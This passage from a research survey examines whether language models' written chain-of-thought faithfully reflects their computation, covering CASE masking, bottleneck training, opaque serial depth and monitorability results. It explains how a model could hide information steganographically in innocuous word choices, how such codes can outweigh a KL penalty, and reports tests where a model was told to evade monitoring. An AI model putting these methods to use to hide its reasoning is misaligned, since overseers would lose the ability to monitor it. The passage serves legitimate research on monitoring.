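### Training on conflicts and masking the question in use

*CASE* also trains the model to follow its text, but in addition it blocks the direct route whenever the model answers. The training data consist of four sets, with texts from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2:

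| Question | Reasoning and answer | Tokens the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | Reasoning and answer |
| Original | Reasoning for a different answer, then that answer | Answer only |
| With the line "An MIT professor believes the answer is …", naming a wrong option | Correct | Answer only |
| Removed | Correct | Answer only |

Because the model learns only the answer tokens in the last three sets, it learns to follow bad reasoning without learning to write it.

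I(A; R | Q) is zero when each question always leads to the same text. The second set avoids this by pairing each question with two texts and two answers. Without the text, a predictor's best option is to give each answer a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 0.69 nats. With the text, the loss can reach 0. The last set raises a Barber–Agakov lower bound on I(R; A).

The set with the professor's opinion aims at completeness. *CASE* proves that

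I(Q; A | R) ≤ E[D(p(A | Q, R) ‖ p(A | Q₂, R))]

where Q and Q₂ are two questions drawn independently from those that could have led to the same text. So if changing the question never changes the answer to a given text, the text is complete. The bound can be loose. Suppose a text fits two equally likely prompts, and the model answers C 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. Then I(Q; A | R) is 0.531 bits, but the bound is 1.268. The training loss is only a substitute for this bound, because the true distributions of answers are unknown.

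When the trained model answers, a mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the question. The options of a multiple-choice question stay visible. For true-or-false questions, the mask covers only 80% of the question's tokens, because otherwise the model might be unable to identify which claim to judge.

*CASE* combines four measures into one score from 0 to 1: how often the answer changes when dots replace the reasoning, how much of the reasoning the model needs before it settles on its answer, how often the answer changes when the reasoning supports a different answer, and how rarely it changes when only the question changes. Across three models and four datasets, *CASE* had the best score in all 12 combinations, on average 37% higher than the next-best method. Its average accuracy was 74.9%, about the same as that of the next-best methods. Answering took 4.55 seconds per question,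 compared with 3.14 for the untrained Llama model.

The paper also tests the training and the mask separately. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions:

| Version | Accuracy | Answer changes with dots | Answer changes with opposing text | Answer changes with new question | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.2% | 4.2% | 96.2% | 35.8% | 0.165 |
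| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 99.4% | 23.0% | 0.217 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 96.8% | 1.8% | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 97.6% | 0.2% | 0.646 |

Applying the mask to a model with no extra training produces 96% of the improvement in the combined score. This confirms the concern about the perturbation tests of Viteri and colleagues. Removing the question makes the model fragile immediately, whatever it has learned. Random guesses among four options would change the answer 75% of the time, so the 61% rate of changed answers mostly reflects how little information the model has left.

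The first row also shows a real model that can answer internally but copies the answer from its text when the text contains one. Replacing the text with dots almost never changes the model's answer, but replacing it with an opposing text almost always does.

The mask could also explain why the benefit seems to carry over to new datasets. After training on StrategyQA, *CASE* scored 0.614 on ARC-Easy, slightly below the 0.627 that the mask scored without training. Training matters more on StrategyQA itself, where it raised Llama's accuracy with the mask from 61.0% to 76.6%.

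Results on StrategyQA also show that a masked question can still affect the answer. Changing the question but not the reasoning text changed the trained model's answer 23% of the time with no mask, and 65% of the time with the whole question masked. With the mask, the model was still right on 71% of the unchanged questions, so it wasn't answering at random. A masked question can affect the answer only through the internal values of later tokens, mainly those of the reasoning text. Blocking the direct links apparently made the model more sensitive to whether its reasoning text fitted the question.

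Deleting the question, as Viteri and colleagues do, also closes this route. *CASE* tried deletion as an alternative to the mask and found lower combined scores, with 0.374 instead of 0.646 on ARC-Easy. This was partly because changing the question still changed 20% of the answers, even though the model could no longer see the question. Those changes must come from something else in the set-up, such as different answer options or random sampling. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on ARC-Easy and 1.2 on ARC-Challenge, so the written reasoning and the options were nearly enough on their own for these questions.

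## Properties that remain unproven

The set-up guarantees that a bottleneck-trained model takes its answer from the reasoning text once the question is deleted. Nobody has proved that the text shows how the model reached the answer, that its words have their usual meanings, that the model had to write it, that training found the best such text, or that only one text is best. Counterexamples to each of these claims are easy to construct.

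### Is a sufficient text a record?

The unproven claim is that if H(A | R) is near zero and the model answers from R alone, the steps in R match the computation that produced the answer. The argument for it is that the model can reach the answer only through the text, so the text must contain the reasoning.

Only the answer has to be in the text. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could work out the answer while reading the question, then write a derivation that happens to be correct. They think the KL penalty and the length limit make this unlikely, but neither rules it out. For example, the written steps for 17 × 24 are short and ordinary whether or not the model had already worked out 408.

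Suppose one model calculates as it writes, while another works out 408 first and then fills in numbers that lead to it. Both write the same texts with the same probabilities and copy their answer from the last line. If someone swaps in a text that ends in 418, both answer 418. Every quantity defined on Q, R and A is therefore the same for the two models, and so is the result of replacing the whole text. Editing a step halfway through may not distinguish them either, because the second model may return to 408, but so may a model that calculates as it writes and checks its work.

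Proving that a model's written reasoning explains its answer would require matching each written step to some of the model's internal values and showing that changing those values changes the later steps as the text implies. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind. The paper applies the logit lens, which converts the values at each layer into predicted tokens, to the open model DeepSeek V3 as it solves small systems of equations. Across 500 problems, each intermediate result became readable just before the model wrote it, as expected if the model calculates while writing. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) cites contrary evidence from Boppana and colleagues, who decoded final answers from internal values long before a monitor could detect them in the text.

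A model may not use a value that researchers can decode from it. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues gave the model a row of dots in place of reasoning and copied the internal values at the dots from one problem into another. In problems that add a number to a recalled fact, the first problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. Running the same test on written steps would reveal more about faithfulness than another test that edits the words, but it would be hard to apply to reasoning that doesn't split into neat intermediate values.

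### Does the text stay in ordinary language?

The claim is that after training, an outside reader can get from the text everything the model gets from it. Viteri and colleagues argue that the KL penalty discourages private codes, and that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, reaches plain reasoning more easily because the model starts out fluent in English.

A model can encode its answer in word choices that don't matter to the reader. Suppose the frozen model would write "so" or "thus" with equal probability at nine points in a text. Those nine choices can encode any whole number from 0 to 511 without making any single text look odd. If each of these numbers is the answer equally often, the word frequencies across all the texts are also normal.

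The KL penalty rises because it compares texts written for the same question. For each of the nine words, the frozen model picks between two options at random, while the trained model always picks the same one, giving a divergence of 9 ln 2 = 6.2 nats. At a weight of 0.1, this adds only 0.62 to the loss. If the answer would otherwise be a guess among about 400 numbers, the code lowers the loss by about 6 nats, far more than the penalty adds.

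Plain working saves just as much as encoded working, and it carries a smaller penalty because the frozen model already tends to write that way. A model also has to know 408 before it can encode it. So when there is nothing to gain from hiding, it seems right to expect training to favour plain language. That expectation is less safe when something else puts plain language at a disadvantage, such as a reward for misleading a monitor.

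The transfer test with GPT-2 can't rule out hidden content. A text might end in a plain "408" while its nine word choices encode the fact that the prompt contained a hint. GPT-2 would still predict 408 better after reading it, so the test shows only that some of the content is readable. A steganographic gap would appear only on a task where knowing about the hint helps. Inspecting the text can also mislead, as Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues point out, because hidden content can look entirely normal and strange wording may be a harmless by-product of training.

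The architecture alone is not enough to prove that the words in a model's reasoning keep their ordinary meaning. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) note in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that transformers can support undetectable hidden encoding, and they expect that enough fine-tuning would produce it. A proof would have to limit how far a given reward can shift the meaning of words from what the model learned from human text. They say only that reasoning training has so far shaped these texts less than pretraining has, which may change as developers scale up reasoning training.

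Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to make a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model benefit from meaningless tokens. The model came to strongly favor certain tokens, but it gained no benefit that lasted at test time. Supervised training also failed. This suggests that it is hard to train a model to benefit from meaningless tokens, at least with these methods.

### Does limited computation force the model to write?

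If a problem takes more consecutive steps than a model can perform between one token and the next, the model has to write something down along the way. This is true almost by definition, but it is hard to know which problems take that many steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the limit by treating the model as a circuit in which each gate combines at most two numbers. **Opaque serial depth** is the length of the longest path through the circuit that doesn't pass through a readable token. Parallel operations count as one level, so adding n numbers takes about log₂ n levels, because the circuit adds pairs of numbers, then pairs of the results, and so on. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the depth is at most 4,490 with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion, so the upper bound is about 2.6 times as high for a model 27 times as large.

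Viteri and colleagues rely on limited computation to explain why their model doesn't just write the answer. But consider their arithmetic task, the sum of fifteen numbers. As a circuit, it needs four levels. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for the depth of a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens:

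depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and a context window of 131,072 tokens, which gives 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. Its architecture doesn't prevent it from adding fifteen numbers at once. It needs written steps because its training didn't teach it to do without them, and further training could change that. As Sheffield and colleagues point out, teaching a model to do several reasoning steps in one pass doesn't change its depth.

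In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two newly taught facts without writing out their reasoning, but could succeed when one of the facts was already known from pretraining. The models are deep enough for far more than two steps, so the failure probably came from how they had learned the facts.

Recent models can do a good deal without written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues asked for immediate answers, then repeated the test with filler such as dots or counting between the question and the answer:

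| Model and task | Immediate answer | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, a recalled fact plus a number | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3, system of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Kimi K2, sum of two recalled facts | 27% | 36% |
| Kimi K2, system of equations | 18% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off, sum of two recalled facts | 39% | 48% |
| Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off, system of equations | 31% | 46% |

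In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler dots. The dots have no content, but they give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. They don't increase serial depth, because values still pass only from lower layers to higher ones.

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 large models and found that filler improved accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. At baseline, after ten examples, Qwen3.5-397B multiplied four-digit numbers with 90.6% accuracy without writing any steps, so 17 × 24 would be a poor test of whether it needs to write them. Its accuracy was close to zero on chains of five to seven operations. The gains from filler are not always due to hidden calculation. In one test with a smaller Qwen model, they persisted even when the filler positions had no access to the question.

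Some of the tasks that Viteri and colleagues used seem to need little writing. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), models limited to 32 tokens of output reached 68–95% on MMLU and ARC. Baherwani and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues, who gradually removed reasoning steps during training until a model solved over half of GSM8K with no visible steps. That is close to the bottleneck-trained Llama model's score with written reasoning, though the models differ. On decision problems that need reasoning, *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reports single-pass accuracies of 53–60% for models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and 62–70% for models with 27 billion. Starting from a model trained to reason didn't help, probably because such a model uses that training only when it writes.

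Proving that a task requires a model to write before answering would mean showing that every circuit that solves the task is deeper than the model. Computer scientists can show this only by assuming unproven conjectures, and the results describe how difficulty grows with input size, not whether a particular question is hard. Even such a proof would show only that the model must write something. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a readable token is a snapshot of part of the computation, which is far from an explanation of the whole.

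The depth also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text and revises it over many passes. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the bound on its depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if its intermediate states are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

### Does training reach the ideal?

It remains unproven that a model trained to the optimum of its reward also meets the criterion that the reward stands in for, such as the two-part description length. Many rewards are based on bounds, so improving the reward should at least push the criterion in the right direction.

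A loose bound on mutual information can rank two texts in the wrong order. Suppose the answer is yes or no with equal probability. One text uses a private code, "red" for yes and "blue" for no, and carries 1 bit of information about the answer. Another states the answer in plain words but is wrong one time in ten, so it carries 0.531 bits. If the predictor can't decode the first text, it gives each answer a probability of 1/2, and the Barber–Agakov bound is 0 for the code and 0.531 bits for the plain text. Training on the bound then favours the plain text, even though the code has higher mutual information with the answer. This error helps human readers, who can understand the plain text but not the code. But if the predictor also learns the code during training, the bound for the code rises to 1 bit and training favours the code instead.

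Training can also stop before it reaches the optimum. Suppose a model writes a useful kind of text once in 10,000 attempts, and training samples eight texts per batch for 1,000 batches. There is a 45% chance that no batch contains such a text, so that training never rewards it. On GSM8K, the full method of Viteri and colleagues did worse than the version without the second gradient term. It also did worse than rejection sampling, which trains only on good texts, scoring 57.1% against 61.6%. Accuracy isn't quite the quantity they trained on, and results vary between runs, but these scores suggest that the full method did not find the best policy.

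A guarantee would need two numbers. Suppose that, for every possible policy, the reward is a lower bound on the criterion with a slack of at most ε, and that training ends within δ of the highest possible reward. The trained policy is then within ε + δ of the best possible value of the criterion:

criterion(trained) ≥ reward(trained) ≥ reward(ideal) − δ ≥ criterion(ideal) − ε − δ

The argument is simple, but nobody has useful values for ε and δ. The slack in the group estimate of mutual information can reach 4 nats even in a simple example. For the description length under a time limit, no one knows how far a language model's code lengths are from the true value. Reinforcement learning on a large network also has no general guarantee of ending near the best policy.

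### Is there one best explanation?

People speak of "the" explanation of an answer, and choosing the text with the lowest description length seems to pick one out. It need not. The steps used so far for 17 × 24 split the 24, but one can just as well split the 17:

- 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408
- 10 × 24 = 240, 7 × 24 = 168, 240 + 168 = 408

Suppose the frozen model assigns the two layouts equal probability and predicts the numbers equally well in both. If the first text takes 1.5 nats to encode and leaves 0.1 nats for the answer, the second does too, so both total 1.6 nats. The model may have used one split, the other, or neither, and we couldn't determine which from the description length even if we could compute it exactly.

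Long sums have far more ties. Fifteen different numbers can be added one at a time in 15! orders, about 1.3 trillion, and every order gives the same total. A language model will probably assign the highest probability to the order used in the question, which breaks the tie by convention. Another frozen model may favor a different order. If one model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the first layout above and 0.2 to the second, and another model reverses these probabilities, each scores a different text higher by 0.92 nats.

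Proving that an explanation is unique would require showing that every other text scores worse, by a margin too large for any reasonable change of frozen model to reverse. This seems hopeless for most problems, because they have several good solutions. Looking for what all the best-scoring texts have in common would be more realistic. For 17 × 24, with a model that can't multiply without writing, the texts that score well all identify both factors and reach 408 through smaller calculations.

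### Do the results hold for larger models?

Viteri and colleagues worked mainly with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Jia and colleagues with models of 1 to 14 billion. The identities and inequalities hold for models of any size, but the measured tendencies might not hold at sizes that were not tested. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks.

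Size is probably not the main factor, though. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether reasoning steps were necessary in 16 frontier models. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, 74–88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on a set of medical questions. The type of training and the task both made a large difference.

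Bottleneck training encourages a model to write out steps only if it can't do the task without writing. A frontier model may not need written steps for GSM8K. The same training could plausibly produce them on problems that are as hard for that model as GSM8K was for Llama 3.1 8B, but experiments on the smaller model are weak evidence that it would.

Some evidence suggests that the newest models write down less of their reasoning. Developers of closed models usually hide the original reasoning texts, so *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) used a custom tool to make the models write out their intermediate reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote down only crucial steps and resolved elementary ones internally. A text produced on request may differ from the model's original reasoning. On open models, where the researchers could compare the two, the requested texts performed about as well as the originals.

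OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI has not seen evidence of hidden encoding in Astra's reasoning, which fits the view that reasoning tends to stay in ordinary language. However, reasoning in plain English can still omit information that a monitor needs.

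The cause of the decrease is unclear. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company's current models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra may be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, and that this may have contributed to the decrease. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it.

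A looped transformer passes only tokens from one step to the next, so bottleneck training could in principle be applied to it, though each token would reflect more unwritten computation. Some proposed designs pass internal vectors between steps instead of tokens. Their opaque serial depth grows with the number of steps, so 1,000 unwritten steps would multiply it by about 1,000. In such a model, deleting the question from the text would not force the model to rely on its written reasoning, because the vectors could still carry the question.
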